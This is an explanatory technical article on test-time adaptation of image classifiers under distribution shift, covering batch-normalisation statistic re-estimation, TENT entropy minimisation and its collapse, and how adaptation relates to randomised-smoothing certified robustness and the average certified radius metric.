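# Test-time adaptation under distribution shift and its effects on certified robustness

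## Distribution shift, batch normalisation and certified predictions

Test-time adaptation methods change a trained model while it is in use, based only on the unlabelled data it receives. In image classification, they aim to recover the accuracy a model loses when the images it receives differ from its training images. Certified robustness, a separate property, is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image below a stated size can alter the classifier's prediction.

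Suppose a model classifies images from a roadside camera. It was trained only on images taken in clear weather, and each prediction comes with a guarantee against small, deliberate changes to the image. Then fog sets in, or the lens drifts out of focus, and the model makes more errors. The operator has thousands of new images but no labels for them. Adapting the model to those images may restore its accuracy, but the operator also wants to keep the guarantee.

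### Distribution shift and common corruptions

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ in a model's training data, $p_S(x,y)$, differs from the one in deployment, $p_T(x,y)$. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the relation between image and label stays the same, as when fog changes how a car looks but not its label. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, as when a screening model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used where the disease is common.

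Most research on test-time adaptation concerns changes in the images, such as corruptions, new sensors or a different visual style. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that real shifts often combine covariate and label shift, which complicates adaptation for any method that takes its statistics from the incoming images.

Developers can also prepare for shift before deployment, for instance by training on data from several sources. Maharana and colleagues point out that such approaches leave the deployed model frozen, so it cannot recover if conditions move beyond what the developers anticipated. Test-time adaptation instead takes a model trained only on the original data and modifies it during deployment, without going back to those data. The images used to compute the modification are called the adaptation set.

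To study any of this, researchers need shifts that they can reproduce. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, produced them by applying synthetic degradations to existing test images. Their 15 corruption types fall into four categories:

| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
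| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This gives 75 corrupted versions of every test image. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The corruptions vary from image to image even at a fixed severity. For example, the fog pattern is randomly generated for each image. Every corrupted image keeps its original label, so errors are easy to count.

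Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how a model performs under conditions it has not seen. They also found that error on clean ImageNet images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% between the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50, but the additional error caused by corruption did not shrink.

### What a batch-normalisation layer computes

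Part of the damage comes from how batch normalisation (BN) layers work. An image classifier passes its input through a series of layers, each of which outputs channels. A channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly a particular pattern appears at each position in the image. A BN layer rescales every channel. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced these layers to make training faster, and they became a standard component of image networks.

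In training, a network processes images in batches. Take one channel and let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be all its values in the current batch, over all images and all positions. The layer computes their mean and variance,

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i, \qquad v_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu_B)^2,$$

and then outputs

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{v_B+\epsilon}} + \beta .$$

The fraction has mean 0 and variance close to 1; the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division numerically stable. The network learns a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each channel, together with its other weights. These parameters can give the channel a different mean and spread where that works better, and with the right values they can undo the normalisation entirely.

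Because $\mu_B$ and $v_B$ come from the whole batch, the output for one image depends on the other images that happen to accompany it. That is acceptable in training but awkward in a deployed model, whose answer about one picture should not vary with the pictures next to it. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output in use to depend "only on the input, deterministically". Once training ends, the layer therefore switches to a stored mean $\mu$ and a stored variance $v$, both estimated from many training batches:

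$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} + \beta .$$

Everything on the right-hand side except $x$ is now constant, so the layer multiplies each value by one number and adds another, and the same image always gives the same result.

The stored values, however, describe the training images. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 2, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. On clear images, values one standard deviation either side of the mean (0 and 4) become −1 and 1. If fog reduces the contrast and changes the channel's actual mean to 3 and its standard deviation to 0.5, the corresponding values (2.5 and 3.5) become 0.25 and 0.75. The next layer was trained on values spread around zero but now receives a narrow band of positive ones. Normalising with the mean and variance of the foggy images instead would make the outputs −1 and 1 again. This replacement is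 the simplest form of test-time adaptation.

### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual measure of its size is the Euclidean or L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that a perturbation of L2 size 1 could change a single pixel by the full 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

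This is a different threat from distribution shift. Nobody chooses fog in order to cause an error, and it alters every image that the camera takes. An adversary works on one image and searches, within a small distance of it, for whatever change does the most harm to this particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, corruption robustness is an average over a set $C$ of corruptions,

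$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

whereas adversarial robustness is a worst case over all perturbations $\delta$ within a small budget $b$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

An experimenter can estimate the average by running the classifier on a corrupted test set. The worst case is much harder to estimate, because there are too many perturbations to try them all.

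Researchers therefore distinguish empirical from certified robustness. An empirical defence has withstood the attacks researchers have tried on it. The most successful kind, adversarial training, generates adversarial images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. But as Cohen and colleagues note, one can conclude only that a specific attack failed to change a particular prediction, and stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that the prediction stays constant throughout some region around the image, whatever the attack, though the proof does not establish that the prediction is correct.

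Randomised smoothing is the certified method that matters here, mainly because it works with networks of any size and design. It builds a smoothed classifier on top of an ordinary network, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class. The noise is much larger than the perturbations in question and, loosely speaking, masks them. If the base classifier gives the same answer on nearly all the noisy copies, no small perturbation of the image can change the majority. The certified radius is the L2 distance below which this provably holds, and it grows with the size of the majority and the strength of the noise.

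Nobody can compute exactly which class a neural network predicts most often under noise, so the procedure estimates it by sampling, typically with 100,000 noisy copies per image, and the resulting certificate holds with high probability (commonly 99.9%). The certified radius is also only a lower bound on the robust radius, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) define in *MACER* as the distance to the nearest image on which the prediction changes. A certified radius of 0.3 rules out successful attacks smaller than 0.3 but does not imply that one of size 0.31 exists.

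The protection lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of ImageNet test images correctly. Its predictions were both correct and certified at that radius for 49% of the images.

### Average certified radius

Certified accuracy of this kind depends on the radius at which one reads it, which makes two classifiers awkward to compare. Zhai and colleagues ran into the difficulty with their own training method on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5 it had a certified accuracy of 59% against 57% for an earlier method, SmoothAdv, but at radius 0.75 the order reversed, with 43% against 47%. They therefore also reported a single number, the average certified radius (ACR), on which their method came out ahead by 0.556 to 0.538. For a smoothed classifier $g$ and a labelled test set $D$,

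$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathrm{CR}(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[g(x)=y],$$

where $\mathrm{CR}(x)$ is the certified radius at $x$ and the last factor is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong prediction thus counts as zero, however large its certificate. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, carried the measure over to corrupted images. They computed an ACR for each corruption type and took the mean over types, which they called mACR; on CIFAR-10-C it averages 15 values.

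Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier which returns the same class for every image can reach an arbitrarily high ACR, given enough noisy samples per image. In one example, with two equally common classes and 50 samples per image, this classifier scores 0.565, while one that classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly scores 0.544. The second classifier scores slightly higher with 100 samples, but lower again with 200. The paper recommends dropping ACR and reporting how the base classifier's accuracy under noise is distributed over the test images.

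The dependence on the number of samples matters little in a comparison that holds the noise level, sample count and test images constant, as a before-and-after test of adaptation should. A more serious objection is that ACR rises far more with improvement on easy images than on hard ones. At a noise level of 0.25, which is common for CIFAR-10, raising the share of noisy copies classified correctly from 40% to 55% gives a previously uncertified image a radius of about 0.03. Raising the share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.19 to the radius without changing the prediction. An adaptation method that mainly corrected predictions on borderline images could therefore improve accuracy noticeably while barely changing ACR.

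### Certificates on shifted images

A certificate for a clear image does not extend to the same scene in fog. Brightening all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of their range looks mild but moves the image an L2 distance of about 5.5. The largest radius that smoothing can certify with noise of 0.25 and 100,000 samples is about 0.95. Ordinary changes in weather or lighting can therefore easily move an image outside the certified region.

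The foggy image can still have a valid certificate of its own, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds wherever an image comes from and whether or not it resembles the training data. But if fog makes the base classifier divide its answers on the noisy copies among several classes, the majority gets smaller and the certified radius shrinks. Sun, Mehra and colleagues found the smallest radii on CIFAR-10-C under fog and low contrast.

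The base classifier may also be consistently wrong. If it classifies a truck in fog as a ship on nearly every noisy copy, the smoothed classifier returns "ship" with a large certified radius, and no perturbation within that radius can change the prediction, even to the correct answer. On a benchmark, the label reveals the mistake, and the image contributes zero to the average certified radius (ACR). The operator of a roadside camera has no labels and sees only a confident prediction with a strong guarantee.

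A base classifier that copes better with fog is therefore desirable, both for its accuracy and for the certificates that depend on it. But test-time adaptation improves how the classifier handles fog by changing it during use. A smoothing certificate applies to one particular classifier, so it does not automatically carry over to the adapted one.

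## Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics from test images

Batch-normalisation (BN) adaptation changes only the means and variances stored in a network's BN layers. It leaves the weights and each channel's learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ unchanged, so it needs no gradient descent.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced the method as AdaBN in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, to adapt trained models to a different kind of image. They hypothesised that a network's weights encode what distinguishes the classes, while its BN statistics describe the kind of image. In a pilot experiment, they ran batches of 64 images through a network trained on ImageNet and recorded the mean and variance of every channel in a layer. Each batch came from one of two collections with the same categories, Caltech-256 and Bing image search results. A linear classifier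 could tell almost perfectly from these statistics alone which collection a batch came from.

### The procedure

BN adaptation works through the network from front to back:

1. Collect an adaptation set of unlabelled images from the conditions in which the model now operates.
2. Run the images forward as far as the first BN layer.
3. For each channel, compute the mean and variance of its values over all images and all positions.
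4. Replace the stored mean and variance with these values, or blend the two.
5. Normalise with the new values, continue to the next BN layer, and repeat steps 3 and 4 there.
6. Once every BN layer has new values, classify images as usual.

The order in which BN layers are re-estimated matters because the inputs to the second layer depend on how the first one normalises. Measuring every layer in a single pass with the old values would give later layers statistics for activations that no longer occur once the first layer changes.

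When the adaptation set fits into one batch, standard software can re-estimate the BN statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, give a few lines of PyTorch code that switch only the BN layers back to training mode, so that each layer normalises by the current batch before passing its output on. To get more exact statistics from a large set, they split the network into stages, passed all the images through one stage and updated its statistics before moving to the next. Li and colleagues used an online algorithm that updates the mean and variance as images arrive, which avoids storing every activation.

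### Replacing or blending the stored values

Complete replacement depends on having enough images to estimate the new statistics well. With only a few, a blend of old and new values is safer. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, write the blend with a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar\mu = \rho\,\mu_{\text{test}} + (1-\rho)\,\mu_{\text{train}}, \qquad \bar s = \rho\,s_{\text{test}} + (1-\rho)\,s_{\text{train}} .$$

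Here $\mu$ is a channel's mean and $s$ is its standard deviation. Setting $\rho=0$ keeps the training values, which gives the ordinary deployed model, while $\rho=1$ uses only the test values.

Schneider and colleagues set the weight by sample size. If the adaptation set has $n$ images, they choose a number $N$ that states how many images the training statistics should count for, and use

$$\rho = \frac{n}{N+n} .$$

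With 8 test images and $N=16$, for example, the test values get a weight of one third. They blend the means in the same way as Nandy and colleagues, but they blend variances where Nandy and colleagues blend standard deviations:

$$\bar v = \frac{n}{N+n}\,v_{\text{test}} + \frac{N}{N+n}\,v_{\text{train}} .$$

The two rules agree when $\rho$ is 0 or 1 and generally differ in between. Suppose a channel had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5 on the test images. An activation of 1.3 then normalises as follows, leaving out $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the small constant $\epsilon$:

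| Values used | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Test | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Even blend of means and standard deviations | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Even blend of means and variances | 0.4 | 0.79 | 1.14 |

The activation lies one standard deviation above the test mean, so normalising it with the test statistics gives 1. Blending variances gives a standard deviation at least as large as blending standard deviations with the same weight, so the normalised values end up slightly closer to zero. This choice does not affect AdaBN, because Li and colleagues replaced the stored values completely.

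### Which shifts the method can undo

Suppose a corruption changes every value $x$ of a channel to $ax+b$, with the same positive $a$ and the same $b$ for all images. The channel's mean changes from $\mu$ to $a\mu+b$ and its standard deviation from $s$ to $as$. Normalising with the new values gives

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{as} = \frac{x-\mu}{s},$$

which is what the layer would have produced without the corruption. A uniform change in brightness or contrast has this form. It multiplies all pixel values by one number and adds another, and a convolution, the weighted sum with which most image networks begin, turns that into a shift and rescaling of each channel. Apart from effects at the image borders and pixels clipped to black or white, the first BN layer can remove the change entirely.

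Most corruptions are less regular. Random noise affects each pixel differently, and blur removes fine detail that no rescaling can restore. But they also shift and rescale the activations in each channel of a trained network, and adaptation corrects that part of their effect. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) plots the activations of a small residual network on CIFAR-10-C. With the stored statistics, corrupted images produced activations outside the range that later layers had received in training, and recomputing the statistics largely returned them to that range.

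The match was still imperfect, because BN treats every channel separately and cannot correct changes in how channels vary together. Li and colleagues considered correcting these correlations too, but decided against it because a batch usually contains fewer images than a layer has features, so the required matrix has no inverse, and because computing inverses at every layer would be slow.

Much of the benefit comes from adapting the early layers. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) divided several networks into thirds and adapted one third at a time. A ResNet-18 classified 73.9% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly without adaptation and 84.3% with all its BN layers adapted. Adapting only the first third gave 83.1%, and only the last third 73.5%. Adapting the last BN layer alone leaves the mismatch uncorrected in all the earlier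 layers, and Nado and colleagues likewise found that it made a network's predictions worse than no adaptation.

Benz and colleagues also adapted the means and the variances separately. On CIFAR-10-C, a 20-layer network was more accurate with new variances alone (79.3%) than with both updated (73.0%). On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 did best with both updated (48.7%), and updating only the means (37.2%) or only the variances (34.2%) made it less accurate than no adaptation (39.2%).

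BN adaptation helps little when images are difficult because of what they show. Schneider and colleagues tried it on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong, and the error rate stayed above 99%. Error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, and from 63.8% to 59.9% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions such as paintings and drawings. They took the contrast with ImageNet-C as evidence that the features the network relies on are still present in corrupted images but wrongly scaled, whereas on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet the network has learned the wrong features.

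Adversarial perturbations are another exception. When Benz and colleagues computed BN statistics from adversarial images, the network became less robust to such attacks. They attributed this to the difference between average-case and worst-case corruptions. This result is no reason to expect BN adaptation alone to protect a classifier from an adversary.

### The experiments of 2020

Three groups tested the method on common corruptions in 2020, using nearly the same basic procedure. Schneider and colleagues argued that the usual ImageNet-C scoring underestimated how robust models were. The benchmark required a model to treat each corrupted image as if it had never seen that corruption. In a hospital or factory, however, the same scanner or camera fault affects a long series of images, and a model could learn from them.

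They therefore scored models without adaptation, with statistics from batches of 8 images, and with statistics from a large set of images sharing one corruption type and severity. For a standard ResNet-50, the large set contained all 50,000 test images, so the statistics came from the images the model then classified. Benz and colleagues used a single random batch of 32 images for each corruption and severity.

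Both groups also tested a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter the training images to make a network more robust. The following table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Model | Source | Adaptation images | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Schneider and colleagues | 8, blended | 39.2% | 48.6% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Benz and colleagues | 32 | 39.2% | 48.7% |
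| Standard ResNet-50 | Schneider and colleagues | 50,000 | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | Benz and colleagues | 32 | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | Schneider and colleagues | 4,096 | 58.1% | 64.5% |

The more robust model still gained five or six points from BN adaptation, so the benefits of robust training and BN adaptation evidently overlap only in part. Benz and colleagues saw larger gains for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. One such ResNet-50 started below the standard model on ImageNet-C and rose from 31.1% to 46.9%.

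Papers on ImageNet-C often report the mean corruption error (mCE) instead of accuracy. This is the model's total error over the five severities of a corruption type, divided by that of the older network AlexNet and averaged over all types. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. Schneider and colleagues used adaptation to lower the mCE of the standard ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2. Adaptation improved all 25 ImageNet models that they took from a public library, typically by about 10 points.

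Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics for every batch of test images, a method they called prediction-time batch normalisation, and reached an mCE of 60.28 with a ResNet-50. Their main interest was calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Networks tend to remain confident when corruption makes them wrong, and recomputing the statistics reduced this problem too.

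Although BN adaptation raises average accuracy, it lowers accuracy on some corruptions. Benz and colleagues tested a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10-C at the middle severity and compared it with networks trained directly on each corruption, whose accuracy gives a rough ceiling. Under Gaussian noise, BN adaptation raised accuracy from 33.4% to 62.3%, against a ceiling of 87.6%. On brightened images, it lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 82.6%, against a ceiling of 91.6%. The unadapted network was already close to the ceiling on brightened images, so new statistics could correct little and could still introduce errors.

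### Where BN adaptation stands now

As of 2026, researchers mostly use BN adaptation as a baseline for more elaborate methods, and it remains a strong one on the standard benchmarks. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested it on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, using a wide residual network and batches of 200 images. BN adaptation raised average accuracy by 12.17 percentage points. TENT, which adds gradient updates to the same re-estimated statistics, raised it by 13.29 points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two overlapped widely.

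The gain depended strongly on the type and severity of the corruption. It averaged 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for the digital corruptions and 4.6 for weather. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.4% at the lowest severity, and from 56.5% to 79.6% at the highest. Adaptation lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 conditions: the three mildest levels of brightness, the two mildest of fog, and the mildest level each of contrast and defocus blur. The original model was already at least 90% accurate in these conditions.

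The losses were much smaller than those Benz and colleagues reported. For example, the mildest brightness change caused a loss of 0.79 points. Larger batches probably explain part of the difference, although the networks also differed. The 2026 results come from one model on one benchmark, so they do not show how common such losses are elsewhere.

A more basic limit is that many networks have no stored statistics to replace. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance separately for each input. Group normalisation does the same for groups of channels within each image. Such networks avoid stale statistics, but they are not necessarily more robust than adapted BN networks. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and another with Fixup, an initialisation method that makes normalisation layers unnecessary. The two scored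 an mCE of 72.4 and 72.0, better than the unadapted BN version at 76.7 but well behind the adapted one at 62.2. They suggested that corruption still shifts the activations in these networks, but that the fixed weights absorb the mismatch, which makes it harder to correct.

Training on very large collections also reduces the benefit. For a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, BN adaptation lowered the mCE from 66.6 to 56.7 when the network was trained only on ImageNet. After pre-training on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same architecture scored 51.7 without adaptation and 51.6 with it, and adaptation raised the mCE of a larger version from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that adaptation hurt a network trained with 300 million additional images. They suspected that such a large collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, which makes the stored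 statistics more useful than those from a small test batch.

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving*, report that established test-time adaptation methods become unstable as driving models grow and often make them worse. They instead add learnable parameters to the BN layer, so that its statistics adjust to each input, and use a two-stage procedure that leaves out unstable samples. With BEVFormer, a detector that combines the views of several cameras, performance improved by at most about 10% across six corruption types at three severities. The method still corrects BN statistics but, unlike plain re-estimation, relies on optimisation during use.

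### The operator's choices

The weight $\rho$ balances two sources of error. Schneider and colleagues analysed a single channel with normally distributed values, estimating its test mean from $n$ independent samples. The expected squared error of the blended mean is

$$(1-\rho)^2(\mu_{\text{train}}-\mu_{\text{test}})^2 + \rho^2\,\frac{v_{\text{test}}}{n},$$

where $\mu_{\text{test}}$ and $v_{\text{test}}$ now stand for the true test values. The first term is the cost of holding on to outdated statistics, and the second is the cost of estimating new ones from few samples. Setting the derivative to zero gives $N = v_{\text{test}}/(\mu_{\text{train}}-\mu_{\text{test}})^2$, so the larger the shift, the less weight the training values should have.

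In experiments on ResNet-50, the best $N$ also depended on $n$. With a single test image, $N=1$ gave the two sets of statistics equal weight and raised the mCE from 76.7 to 117.8, while $N=16$ lowered it to 71.4. With 512 images, every value of $N$ from 1 to 256 gave an mCE of about 62. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 for fewer than 32 images, and found that dropping the training statistics works well with 100 or more.

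These rules of thumb take no account of the size of the shift, although mild shifts are where adaptation tends to do harm. An operator can measure the shift without labels. For one channel, the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions is

$$(\mu_{\text{train}}-\mu_{\text{test}})^2+(s_{\text{train}}-s_{\text{test}})^2,$$

which comes to 0.89 in the example above. Schneider and colleagues scaled this distance by the training variance and averaged it over the layers. Within a category such as noise or weather, the error rate rose almost in a straight line with it. But a line fitted to one weather corruption predicted an average error of 43% on the others, where the true figure was 54%. The distance is better suited to detecting that conditions have changed than to estimating how many errors the model now makes.

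The operator must also decide how often to recompute the statistics. Doing so for every batch follows changing conditions closely, but then the prediction for one image depends on the images that arrive with it. A running average moves the stored mean a small step $\alpha$ towards each new batch,

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mu + \alpha\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

and does the same for the variance. Schneider and colleagues found that this came close to adaptation on the full test set even when images arrived one at a time. A larger $\alpha$ forgets old conditions sooner. Either way, the classifier keeps changing while it is in use.

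The remaining option is to compute the statistics once and then hold them fixed. Nado and colleagues computed them from the first batch of 500 images for each corruption and severity and reused them for all later batches, with only a marginal loss in performance. Most of the benefit therefore comes from matching the statistics to the current conditions, and recomputing them for each batch adds very little. With fixed statistics, the model's prediction for an image again doesn't depend on the other test images, but the statistics go out of date when conditions such as the weather change.

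Re-estimating the statistics assumes that the adaptation images share one shift. Benz and colleagues consider that reasonable for a car, since weather usually stays the same for a while and the system can collect new images after a change. Nandy and colleagues are more doubtful, because a web service that receives unrelated images from many users has no common shift to estimate, and even a car may not see a varied enough mix of objects to give representative statistics.

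Mixing corruptions weakens the correction because the pooled statistics may fit none of them. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 0.5 under both fog and noise, but a mean of −1 under fog and 1 under noise. An equal mixture has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. After normalisation, the foggy images have a mean of −0.89 and the noisy ones 0.89, each with a standard deviation of 0.45, so neither group has the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the next layer received in training.

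When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, re-estimating the statistics reduced error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues got a better result from batches of 500 images with up to 19 corruption types. Recomputed statistics still beat the stored ones, though by less than with a single type, and the comparison concerned calibration. Where conditions alternate, an operator can keep separate statistics for each, as Li and colleagues did for images from several sources, if there is a way to tell which condition a new image belongs to.

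## Updating the model by minimising the entropy of its predictions

Entropy minimisation extends BN adaptation by also training some of the network's learned parameters on the test images. Because these images have no labels, the method cannot measure prediction error as ordinary training does. It uses the entropy of each prediction, a measure of uncertainty, and changes the parameters to make the network more confident.

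If a network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

The entropy of a prediction approaches 0 as the probability concentrates on one class, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln C$ when all $C$ classes are equally likely. In nats, the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm, this maximum is about 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

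### How TENT works

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which many later ones build. TENT, short for test entropy, discards the stored BN means and variances and makes the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of every BN channel trainable. These are less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. For each batch of test images, TENT then does the following:

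1. Run the batch forward, normalising every BN layer by the batch's own mean and variance.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction and average it over the batch.
4. Run backward through the network to get the derivative of this average with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
5. Move each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one small step in the direction that lowers the entropy, and keep the new values for the next batch.

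The model predicts on each batch before updating on it, so the predictions benefit only from updates on earlier batches. A second forward pass after the update would let them benefit from the current batch too, but would take more compute.

Within one channel, a BN layer outputs $y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the normalised value. If $L$ is the average entropy, the derivatives in step 4 are

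$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,\hat{x}_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}.$$

Both sums run over all images and positions in the batch, so every image influences the same two numbers.

Restricting the update to these parameters was important. When Wang and colleagues updated the whole network instead, it never did better than the unadapted model. Updating only the last layer could help at first, but further optimisation made performance worse.

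On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, a 26-layer network classified 59.2% of images correctly without adaptation, 82.7% with BN adaptation and 85.7% with TENT. On ImageNet-C, TENT reached 56.0% accuracy when it adapted as the images arrived, compared with 50.1% for BN adaptation. When TENT adapted on corrupted CIFAR-100 training images, its test error was almost the same as when it adapted on an equal number of test images, which suggests that the new parameters fit the corruption rather than the particular images.

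### What one gradient step does to a prediction

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, or logit, $z_k$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising $z_k$ raises $p_k$ at the rate $p_k(1-p_k)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_j p_k$. Putting these rates into the derivative of $H$ and simplifying gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\ln p_k + H).$$

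Suppose a network with three classes gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is about 0.80 nats. The last column shows the result of a descent step of size 1 taken directly on the logits:

| Class | Probability | Derivative of entropy | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| Truck | 0.20 | +0.16 | 0.14 |
| Car | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.07 |

Descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the logit for "ship" and lowers the other two. The entropy falls to about 0.65. If the image shows a truck, this is the wrong direction. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, would have derivatives of 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so a step on it would lower "ship" and raise "truck", but computing it requires the label.

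More generally, a step on one prediction raises the logit of every class whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here. The highest class probability exceeds this threshold unless all classes are equally likely, in which case the derivatives are zero. But TENT changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the whole batch, so it cannot adjust one image's logits separately, and the effect on each image also depends on the others.

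### Why confidence can stand in for correctness

Entropy minimisation relies on confident predictions being right more often. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and that more severe corruption produced higher entropy. If the model's most probable class is correct for most images in a batch, most of the gradient contributions push towards correct answers. Because the model uses the same parameters for every image, an update that helps with this majority may also correct some of the others.

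That argument is informal. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, both entropy and the classification loss usually fell after adaptation. But the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so a large drop in entropy is only weak evidence of a large improvement in the predictions.

The argument also fails if the network's predictions are mostly wrong to begin with. A network trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) misclassified 18.2% of handwritten digits (MNIST), and TENT cut this error to 10.0% in one pass over the data. A network trained on MNIST started with an error of 71.3% on SVHN, and TENT raised it to 79.8%.

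TENT does not help with every mild shift. It brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, even though networks make more errors on these test sets than on the original ones. Other researchers collected both sets by repeating the procedures used for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### How the update fails, and the signs without labels

Entropy minimisation can reinforce confident errors. If the network classifies a truck in fog as a ship, each update raises the probability it assigns to "ship" for similar images. Average entropy falls both in this case and when adaptation succeeds, so an operator cannot use it to distinguish the two.

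Disagreement between predictions is a better sign of error. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes AETTA, which estimates an adapting model's accuracy by running it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If the prediction for an image changes between these runs, it is less likely to be right. An error repeated in every run would still go unnoticed.

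In a more drastic failure, called collapse, the network assigns nearly every image to one or a few classes. Wang and colleagues recognised that the entropy of a single prediction falls to zero if the network puts all the probability on the most likely class, whatever the image shows. They expected to prevent this by optimising shared parameters over a whole batch. But changes to the shared parameters can also make the network favour the same class for every image, which lowers the entropy of the whole batch.

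Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) recorded such a collapse in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*. They ran TENT on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, using ImageNet images with Gaussian noise. It worked well at severity 3, but at severity 5 the predictions drifted towards a single class. The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, suddenly rose and then fell almost to zero. The fall follows from the formula above, because the derivative of the entropy vanishes once predictions are fully confident, whether right or wrong. Further updates can then do almost nothing to reverse the collapse. An operator would see the range of predicted classes narrow, the gradient norm spike and the average entropy become abnormally small.

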